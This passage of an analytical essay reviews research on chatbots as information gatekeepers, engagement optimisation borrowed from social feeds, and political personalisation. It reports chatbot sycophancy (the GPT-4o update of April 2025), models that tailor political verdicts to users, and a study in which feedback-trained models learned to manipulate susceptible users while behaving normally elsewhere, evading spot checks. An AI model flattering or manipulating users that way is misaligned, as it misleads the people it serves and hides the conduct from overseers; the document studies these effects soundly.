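Defenders of chatbots reply that users aren't stuck with the first answer, because they can ask for the other side. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether people do this and whether it helps, and it goes against the gatekeeper view. They assigned 194 people one of four debated topics, such as whether to ban bottled water, and gave each person either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed the arguments they knew for and against, both before and after doing their research. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users added 2.58, a difference well within chance. The two groups also reasoned about equally well when explaining their positions, and ended up equally certain of them. Chatbot users sent about three prompts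 each, so many of them continued past the first reply.

The experiment's design favored chatbots, though. Participants had just had to list arguments on both sides of the question, so they would probably look for both. The topics were old and familiar, the chatbot covered them thoroughly, and most participants were well-educated and lived in South Africa. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one. Yu and colleagues point to a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who used language models gained shallower knowledge than people who searched.

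*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared how people look for information with ChatGPT and with search, and attributed differences in how they filtered it partly to ChatGPT giving them fewer ways to select for themselves. That is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, since people can do less of the selecting and still learn as much when the chatbot selects well. A harder test would use a new local dispute, tell participants nothing about its sides, and have the chatbot leave one side out. The reply would hold if ordinary follow-up questions revealed the missing side, and fail if people mostly asked for more detail about the side they had been given.

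Citations are supposed to help in a similar way, by letting users check the answer. But they help only people who open them, and in a Pew study cited in *Answer Bubbles*, users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that references can discourage checking by giving the impression that someone has already done it. Checking may also help less than one would hope. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler watched 22 people work through four tasks each and found almost no correlation (0.03) between trying to verify an answer and getting it right. The figure covers web search as well as chat, so it is a problem for both sides of the argument, though with so few participants the study can't rule out a modest benefit. A citation also leads to a page that the model used, so even a careful reader may learn nothing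 about the pages it didn't use. The case for citations would be stronger with evidence that people who open them often find views missing from the answer.

Competition could protect a town even if nobody there uses more than one chatbot. Suppose the most popular chatbot, with 60% of the town's users, omits the case against the plant, and its rivals include it. Then 40% of users still see the minority view, more than the 23% who would have seen it through the middle list. The protection disappears if every chatbot omits the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues fear this because companies train their models on similar data by similar methods. They cite the experiment in which Jiang and colleagues asked models of different makes and sizes for a metaphor for time, and all of them gave one of the same two.

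But chatbots that use similar metaphors don't necessarily leave out the same information about reactor costs. Chatbots with web access draw on different sources, and Grok and Perplexity agreed on only about half of the claims that both had checked on X. To find out whether chatbots share omissions, researchers would have to ask every major chatbot the same disputed questions and record whether the same arguments are missing from all their answers.

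### Searchers who never scrolled

The list of search results may never have been worth much. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) reports that searchers commonly look at only a few top pages, which often leaves their health questions unanswered. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), an eye-tracking study, found that users concentrated on the top items even more than usual when the results page included a direct answer.

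This reply is correct about many people. If residents never looked past the third link, and the three dissenting pages all ranked lower, the list would hide the minority view from them as completely as the worst answer in the table. The reply is weaker about the town as a whole, because a reporter or a stubborn opponent of the plant will read to the bottom of the page, and others will learn from them. Click records could show how often people open a minority page when they search on a disputed question rather than for something like a cinema's opening hours. If almost nobody does, chatbots have removed an option that people rarely used.

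### The newspaper editor

One reply accepts that the chatbot is a gatekeeper but denies that anything is wrong with being one. Newspaper editors have always decided what to leave out, and few people think they should print everything news agencies send. An experiment alone can't settle whether this reply is right, because the answer depends on what people are entitled to expect from a gatekeeper.

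For Shah and Bender, the comparison gives chatbots a duty as well as a licence. They hold that a system that answers questions takes on journalists' responsibility to avoid false balance, which means setting a fringe claim beside a well-supported one just because the two conflict. If the three dissenting pages about electricity bills all repeat one lobby group's discredited estimate, a good editor would leave them out or say why they are wrong. In that case, the answer in the bottom row of the table might be the best one. The seven-to-three ratio measures only how many people published each view, so a chatbot that simply reproduced it would be doing poor editorial work.

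Editors differ from chatbots in other ways that matter more. A newspaper prints the same page for all its readers, so a rival paper or a councillor can see what it left out and object in public. Readers usually know which way the paper leans, and they can find out who edits it. The chatbot's reply to one resident is private, and no named person decided to omit the cost overruns. A local editor's misjudgement also affects mainly one area, whereas a company that changes its model alters the answers in every town at once.

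Editors also have a mixed record. American television networks had editors who were well respected in their profession and still, for a time, kept the case for civil disobedience off the air.

Part of the comparison can be tested by having specialists read a chatbot's answers to disputed questions and mark which omissions they would have made themselves. The editor's defence would be supported if the omissions follow the strength of the evidence, and refuted if they follow the company's commercial or political interests. In 2022 Shah and Bender thought that language models were very far from being able to make such judgments reliably. Today's models are much more capable, and how well they make these judgments needs to be measured.

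## Whether chatbots are optimised for engagement as feeds are

Brady and Finkel expect chatbot companies to pick a measurable behaviour and tune their products until users do more of it, as feed companies did. Outsiders know a good deal about how Facebook did this because Frances Haugen, a product manager there, gave internal documents to Congress, and journalists later obtained them. Outsiders know much less about chatbot companies, and the case that they do the same rests mostly on the mathematics of training and one well-documented accident.

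### How one weight can reorder a feed

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write out the rule that recommender systems typically use. For a user *u* and a post *i*:

score(u, i) = w₁ × f₁(u, i) + w₂ × f₂(u, i) + w₃ × f₃(u, i) + …

Each *f* is usually the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on the post, such as liking it or commenting on it. Each *w* is a weight, the number of points the company awards for that action. Companies mostly choose the weights through A/B tests, in which they give random groups of users different versions of the product and compare their behaviour.

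Facebook's points for 2018 are public because Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported them from internal documents. Facebook used them to measure how much interaction a post produced. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Suppose the software has to order two posts about the town's nuclear plant, and makes these (invented) predictions about the resident:

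| | Newspaper's cost study | Neighbour's furious post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of a reaction emoji | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a comment is worth 5 points | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 points | 0.70 | 1.13 |

When a comment counts for 30 points, the cost study scores 0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.70. The furious post ranks above it, even though the resident is almost four times as likely to like the cost study. The furious post ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 8.5 points. This can happen without anyone at Facebook having an opinion about nuclear power or wanting to promote anger.

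### What the points did to Facebook

Facebook presented the 2018 change as a move away from passive viewing. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, said the aim was to help people connect with one another. The internal documents show that Facebook had another motive, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

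By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time spent fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had publicly predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. A chatbot company could therefore sincerely promise not to maximise time spent and still optimise for engagement.

Publishers and politicians soon worked out which posts Facebook's ranking rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while self-care articles and news videos struggled, and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change in ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, but Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight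 on reshared material was amplifying angry voices.

Facebook staff proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the software predicted would collect comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of resharing. Facebook made that change for civic and health topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to her memo, not to launch it if it materially reduced the interaction score. Facebook did reduce the weight it gave to emoji reactions. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company had valued every reaction, including the angry face, at five likes. By September 2020 a reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

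### What people react to and what they say they want

A company might defend this by saying that people get what they choose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested that defence on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

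Overall, users liked the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest-first ones, and they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. People were replying to tweets they would rather not have seen, and anger was by far the emotion that the ranking amplified most in the political tweets.

A study of X published in August 2026 gives similar evidence. Users engaged more with posts they disagreed with than with posts they found palatable, according to Stanford University (2026). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes this as X driving engagement by getting users to fight in the replies.

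Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what users said they wanted. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and cut hostility towards the reader's own party. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce, because the pool was tiny and half of it came from the engagement ranking. Still, this may be the most useful feed experiment for thinking about chatbots, because chatbot companies also train on what people say they prefer. It suggests that selecting content this way removes much of the outrage but leaves people more comfortable with what they already think.

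### Why the feed experiments disagree about attitudes

Angrier posts don't necessarily make angrier citizens, and on this the large experiments appear to contradict each other.

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises what happened. These users engaged less and spent less time on the apps. Their hostility towards the other party didn't measurably change, nor did their positions on issues or their turnout. (A companion experiment, which cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, didn't change attitudes either.)

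In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran in summer 2023 without X's help, paying 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching to newest-first had no detectable effect on these views. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

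Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed people's hostility towards the other party by reordering their X feeds. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing attitudes such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, then moved those posts up or down. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States. However, both estimates are only just statistically significant, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

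Much of the contradiction arises because the teams changed different things. Switching to a newest-first feed changes many things at once, some with opposing effects. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also showed people more from moderate friends, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Piccardi and colleagues changed only the one thing most likely to affect hostility.

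It also matters whether users are switching the algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who got the algorithm began following conservative activists, and people who later leave the algorithm keep seeing the accounts they follow. That would explain why removing an algorithm in 2020 changed so little, since the Facebook users had already spent years with it. This explanation isn't certain, because only 24% of the X users had initially chosen the newest-first feed, and they may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

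The results also depend on what the teams asked. Opinions about current news change more easily than party loyalty, and Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on those opinions. In the Facebook study, the algorithm also changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its normal feed around the election. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in that period. So Guess and colleagues compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was showing a smaller share of untrustworthy news than usual.

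None of these experiments could capture what happened to the Polish party's posts, because if ranking changes what everybody writes, people in both arms of an experiment read the changed posts.

The X result matters for anyone planning similar work on chatbots, because an experimenter who switches flattery off for a month might find no change in people's opinions even if the previous three years of flattery had changed them.

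### How preference training magnifies a small taste

A chatbot has no stock of posts to sort, and nobody gives it points per comment. The nearest equivalent to the feed's weights is the reward model. It gives each answer a number *r*, and the company fits these numbers so that they predict which of two answers people will choose:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is 0.2 higher, it is 55%.

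Next, the company trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started with. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The strength of the penalty is usually written β. Suppose there are only two possible replies to someone's opinion about the nuclear plant, one that agrees (A) and one that raises a difficulty (B). The starting model agrees with probability p₀, and training has to pick a new probability *p* that maximises

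p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The part before the minus sign is the average reward, and the square bracket measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. At the maximum the slope with respect to *p* is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

In words, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e raised to the reward gain divided by the penalty strength. A gain of 0.2 at a strength of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. If the starting model agreed in 20% of cases, here is how often the trained one would:

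| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93% |

The people comparing answers chose the agreeing one 55 times in 100, only slightly more often than not. If the penalty is weak enough, a chatbot trained on their choices ends up agreeing nearly always, even though no one asked for that.

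Under the same formula, training can also make agreeing replies rarer. If raters notice that the agreeing reply gets the plant's cost wrong and mark it down by 0.3, its net advantage becomes −0.1, and at a strength of 0.1 it falls from 20% of replies to about 8%. Preference training should therefore make chatbots more accurate on questions where raters can check the facts and more agreeable on the rest, which include most disputed political questions.

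In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and companies mix in other rewards, such as automatic tests of whether code runs. But the small preference for agreement is real. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people preferred.

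### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which this went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly posted examples of the updated model praising bad ideas and endorsing users' anger, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change in the update had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update. None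 of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

This resembles Facebook's experience with comments. Both companies added a signal that seemed benign and directly from users, and both had staff who sensed a problem that the metrics didn't show. OpenAI reversed its update within days, while Facebook kept its comment points for years. One reason may be that extreme flattery is embarrassing and easy to screenshot. If the model had agreed with users only a little too often, there would have been no screenshots, and OpenAI might still be using it.

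A thumbs-up doesn't measure whether a user comes back, so OpenAI's account alone doesn't show that anyone optimised for engagement. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the version OpenAI chose had won partly because users in the A/B test were more likely to return to it daily. They also described an internal memo from that October in which the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Return visits therefore counted in at least one launch decision, but the article doesn't establish whether they were ever part of the training reward.

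Training directly on user feedback can teach language models to manipulate users, not just flatter them. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would have missed it. The models were small by current standards and the users were simulated, so the study shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

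### Whether people prefer to be flattered

If users disliked sycophancy, competition would get rid of it. Two sets of experiments suggest that they mostly don't.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more willing to use it again.

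*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and judged them unbiased, but saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

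That last result weakens Hanania's commercial argument, since people who want an unbiased chatbot may pick the flattering one for that very reason.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic conversations brought people closer together, while Rathje and colleagues found that they hardened opinions. The two findings can be reconciled. Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take the user's side, and traced the hardening to the one-sided facts those chatbots supplied. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot still brought up considerations on the other side. People seem to enjoy the warm tone, but the selection of facts is what moves their opinions, so a company could in principle keep the warmth and supply both sides.

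Saying that one would use a chatbot again is also different from using it for months. Apart from the report about OpenAI's A/B test, little public evidence connects sycophancy to actual retention, and the companies hold almost all the data.

### Where the money comes from

Brady and Finkel report that OpenAI announced tests of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and that by February hundreds of millions of people on the free tier could see them. Within six weeks, ad revenue was running at over $100 million a year, from more than 600 advertisers. Google has told advertisers that it plans to put ads in Gemini, and Meta already uses people's interactions with its assistant to target ads on its other services. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said that advertisers would be able to buy space in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the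 EU*). The DSA will require OpenAI to publish a repository of those ads.

Still, $100 million from ads is small compared with subscription revenue. Even at $5 a month each, ChatGPT's 100 million paying users would bring in $6 billion a year, sixty times as much. The ad figure is from the first weeks and has surely grown. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from ads. Based on today's revenue, OpenAI has much more reason than Facebook ever had to please paying users.

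How far subscriptions discourage optimising for engagement depends on what paying customers want. A firm that buys a chatbot to write software loses money when the chatbot praises broken code, so business customers push developers towards accuracy. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of messages on consumer plans were unrelated to work. Subscribers can also want warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for those who paid. Subscription businesses also depend on renewals, which gives them a reason to keep users coming back. Advertising is the main way to earn money from the large majority of users who pay nothing.

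A better argument against the comparison with feeds is that each chatbot reply uses expensive computing, while showing someone one more post costs Facebook almost nothing. A subscriber on a flat fee who chats all evening is therefore less profitable than one who asks two questions and leaves. Ads can change this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reply costs 0.2 cents to produce and one reply in ten carries an ad that earns 1 cent. The company then takes in an average of 0.1 cents per reply, so it loses money as conversations get longer. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and if its cost fell by three-quarters, the average reply would make a profit and the company would have a reason to encourage longer conversations.

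Advertising doesn't have to reward long sessions, either. Google became rich from search ads, which reach people when they want to buy something. When someone searches for a toaster, Google earns money if that person clicks an ad and leaves. A chatbot that sells ads beside shopping questions could work the same way, and would gain little by sympathising with a user's politics for an hour. Brady and Finkel's claim that free products paid for by ads must capture attention fits television and feeds much better than search. If advertisers come to pay for ChatGPT's ads by the number of people who see them, Brady and Finkel's forecast becomes more likely. If they pay by purchase, the danger is closer to the one Schneier described, a biased recommendation.

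OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, also tells them not to flatter. But the same 2025 post said that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Facebook similarly replaced time spent with daily users as a measure in 2018. Counting return visits does not show whether people come back because the chatbot is useful or because they enjoy being agreed with.

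### Approval in place of outrage

The feed research that applies best to chatbots is the work on proxies. A company that optimises for a quick reaction gets more of whatever produces that reaction, including things that users wouldn't choose on reflection and that the company never intended. This happened with comments on Facebook and thumbs-up ratings on ChatGPT, and the mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect it again wherever raters can't check the facts.

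The concern about outrage mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. A feed counts an argument as engagement whichever side the user takes. In a private chat, disagreement comes from the chatbot itself, and the user can penalise it with a thumbs-down or by closing the window, which pushes the chatbot towards agreement. No outside author competes for the user's reaction inside the conversation, as the Polish party did in the feed, though some businesses do want chatbots to recommend them. The likelier harm is probably not angry crowds but a large number of people who are each a little too sure of themselves, which would be much harder to see from outside.

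Stepanov's memo came close to settling whether Facebook put engagement above other goals, because it recorded a specific fix, what Zuckerberg thought it might sacrifice, and the refusal to launch it more widely. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists many more such documents, including a test that gave less weight to predicted angry reactions and notes on planned changes to the interaction score. One employee wrote that usage fell immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off.

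The matching records at a chatbot company would be its launch reviews. They would show which metrics a new model has to improve before release, and whether a fall in daily users can block a model that scores better on accuracy. The training records would show which signals feed the reward, how much weight each gets, and whether any of them comes from return visits or conversation length. The A/B tests matter most when the goals conflict because a blunter version gave better answers but lost users. Brady and Finkel are wrong about OpenAI so far if it shipped the blunter version in most of those cases and kept doing so after ads arrived on the free tier.

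## Whether chatbots give people with different views different information

A chatbot that agreed with everybody would tell supporters of the nuclear plant one thing and opponents another, and neither group could easily notice. The activist Eli Pariser made a similar accusation against search engines and feeds in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In its best-known example, two friends searched Google for "BP" during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. Pariser argued that as companies personalised more of what they showed, people would end up in separate worlds of information that they had not chosen.

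Strictly speaking, a filter bubble forms when personalisation narrows what a person sees. An opponent of a nuclear plant who befriends only other opponents, or who searches only for reactor accidents, may see just as little of the other side without any personalisation. *Filter bubble* (2019), an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, criticises journalists and scholars for using the term interchangeably with "echo chamber", which makes the two hard to tell apart. The difference matters to a regulator because a company can switch off personalisation but can't make people ask different questions.

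### What tests of search engines and feeds found

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák and Sapieżyński, 2017), an extended version of an audit first published in 2013, compared the Google results of 200 real people with those of a new account with no history for the same queries. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation, or roughly one link on a page of ten. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8%. The only user traits found to have a measurable effect were being logged in and the IP address, which indicates roughly where someone is.

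Some tests found more personalisation. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) reports a test of academic searches in which only 53% of results appeared in both the personalised and the unpersonalised lists. But the researchers removed personalisation with tools that also hide the searcher's location, so some of the difference may come from location rather than from who was searching.

Neither result concerns politics. *Google News and machine gatekeepers* examined 775 stories that Google News recommended to real participants. The slant of the stories had little to do with the participants' politics, except that right-wing participants were more likely to see stories unfavourable to immigration.

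*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the news that Google showed people with the news they then read. Google showed Democrats and Republicans slightly different news, but the differences were inconsistent and came partly from what people had typed. The news they chose to read differed more consistently. On a scale of news sources from −1 (left) to 1 (right), strong Republicans chose news 0.10 further right than independents did in 2018 and 0.08 further right in 2020, even after adjusting for the wording of their searches. Strong Democrats chose news 0.10 further left than independents did in 2018 and 0.03 further left in 2020. *Automated Serendipity*, which used survey data from four countries, found that people who search for news also use more news sources than people who don't, though keen news readers may simply do more of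 both.

*Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the US in 2020 and found that most of what people saw came from like-minded sources. But political information and news made up only a small part of it, and many of those sources were friends and Pages that users had chosen. In the study's experiment, seeing fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't change people's attitudes.

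Recent audits of YouTube have found no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism and only very mild ideological narrowing, according to *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). Extreme videos were offered mostly to users who chose to watch them. Experiments with automated accounts also found that the recommendation software steered people with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. Researchers still disagree about whether the software leans left or right overall.

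Pariser was right that personalisation existed but mostly wrong about how far it would separate people politically. That is little reassurance about chatbots, because the older software relied mainly on users' behaviour and could detect little of what a video or article argued, whereas a language model can distinguish a pro-nuclear argument from an anti-nuclear one.

Ghasemian and colleagues gave language models the real viewing histories of 97 Americans and had them reorder the thirty videos YouTube had suggested at each point to suit the viewer. The new order was more relevant but ideologically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had already watched some. An added instruction to broaden the range and demote such videos removed much of the problem. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the test shows what the software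 would offer rather than what people would choose. Still, it suggests that the mild results for YouTube don't carry over to recommenders that use language models.

### How users narrow their own answers

People can also get one-sided information from a system that treats everyone identically. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how this happens. In their account, people type queries that presuppose what they already believe, the software returns the results most relevant to those words, and the results leave the belief roughly unchanged.

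The researchers first asked 768 people for their views on six subjects, including nuclear energy, and for the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the terms. Most were neutral, but between 9% and 34% leaned one way, depending on the subject, and they tended to lean toward the person's existing view. The link was weak, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. It was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had wanted to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant in search terms seems to be accidental.

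Leung and Urminsky then assigned the search terms at random. Some participants googled "Nuclear energy is good" and others googled "Nuclear energy is bad", and afterwards everyone gave their opinion. In a separate study, participants read ChatGPT's answers to the same phrases. The table shows how far apart the two groups' opinions were, in standard deviations.

| Subject | People's own search terms that leaned one way | Gap after opposite Google searches | Gap after opposite ChatGPT answers |
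|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view, but readers still shifted toward the view their question implied. ChatGPT divided people far less than Google did on nuclear energy but more on crime rates, so neither system is clearly safer. These results are for GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model may be more likely to challenge the wording of a question.

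These gaps are large because the researchers assigned people to opposite extremes. Another study measured the effect when people chose their own search terms. Of 751 participants interested in caffeine and health, some used their own terms and the rest all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. Among those given the balanced query, it predicted a 0.55-point difference, so people still mostly kept their earlier beliefs. The slant of people's own search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, which suggests that narrow queries are a real but small cause of stubborn opinions.

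Leung and Urminsky also tested ways to fix the problem. Asking people to do a second search made no difference. Asking them beforehand to imagine how the opposite search term might change their minds cut the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. The researchers also built two chatbots, told one to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives, and had 793 people ask about age and mental ability. The broad answers raised the average rating of older people's abilities from 3.40 to 3.98, and participants found them just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. Experiments with a custom search engine gave similar results.

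Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the software works better than prompting the user. But they never compared the two in a single experiment, and prompting did fairly well, nearly halving the gap. They also measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. The practical argument for changing the software is stronger, because a user has to notice a prompt and act on it every time, while a broader answer reaches people who make no effort. However, most of the topics they tested were ones like caffeine, where few people's views are part of their identity. They accept that broader results might achieve little where people actively resist changing their minds.

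*Generative Echo Chamber* (2024) reports two experiments in which participants who searched with a chatbot asked more one-sided questions than those who used an ordinary search engine. The bias grew when the researchers gave the chatbot opinions that matched the user's.

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search*, found something similar in a non-political experiment. Residents of New York and New Jersey searched several thousand concerts, plays and sports events for one they wanted, with a chance to win tickets to it. Some used menus and a keyword box, others a chatbot, and others both. People with only the chatbot spent 26% longer, and people with both tools valued the event they chose about 22% more. Without a menu, chatbot users asked only for the kinds of event they already had in mind, some of which weren't on offer, though those looking for a particular artist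 or team did fine. Newer models didn't help, but it did help to keep the menus alongside the chatbot.

A disputed local plan doesn't come with a list of arguments, but a page of ten headlines partly makes up for this by showing a resident that other people are worried about water use or impressed by the tax revenue. This may also explain why Yu and colleagues found no disadvantage for chatbot users, since listing arguments beforehand had given everyone a rough overview of them.

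### What chatbots tell users whose politics they can infer

None of this involves personalisation, so Pariser's own question is still open. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the most careful test so far and covers 7,500 conversations with six systems. Over seven messages, a scripted user gradually revealed a view, such as strong opposition to abortion. The user then asked a plain question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a direct answer. Users on each subject followed the same script except for the views they revealed.

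Timoneda had two language models score each answer on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that laid out both sides without endorsing either counted as taking no side.

| System | Answers on abortion that took no side | Average position when it took one, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
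| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | too few answers to say |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

Five of the six models mostly gave everyone both sides, which is close to the opposite of a filter bubble. The exception was GPT, from the maker of the most widely used chatbot. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude also treated users differently, though more subtly. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with 3% of its answers to everyone else, a difference users would have no way of knowing about.

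Five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer on whether climate change is a serious, human-caused problem and on whether Nazism was wrong, but all six shifted towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda infers that the systems are able to adapt to users' political views but are held back by policy. If so, a company could drop that policy in its next release. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodates only conservatives.

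These differences are in the chatbots' verdicts, and two people can get different verdicts but the same facts. *AI Pandering* comes closer to testing whether the facts differ. It had a language model play five kinds of American voter, from far right to far left, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot ended up agreeing with the simulated user.

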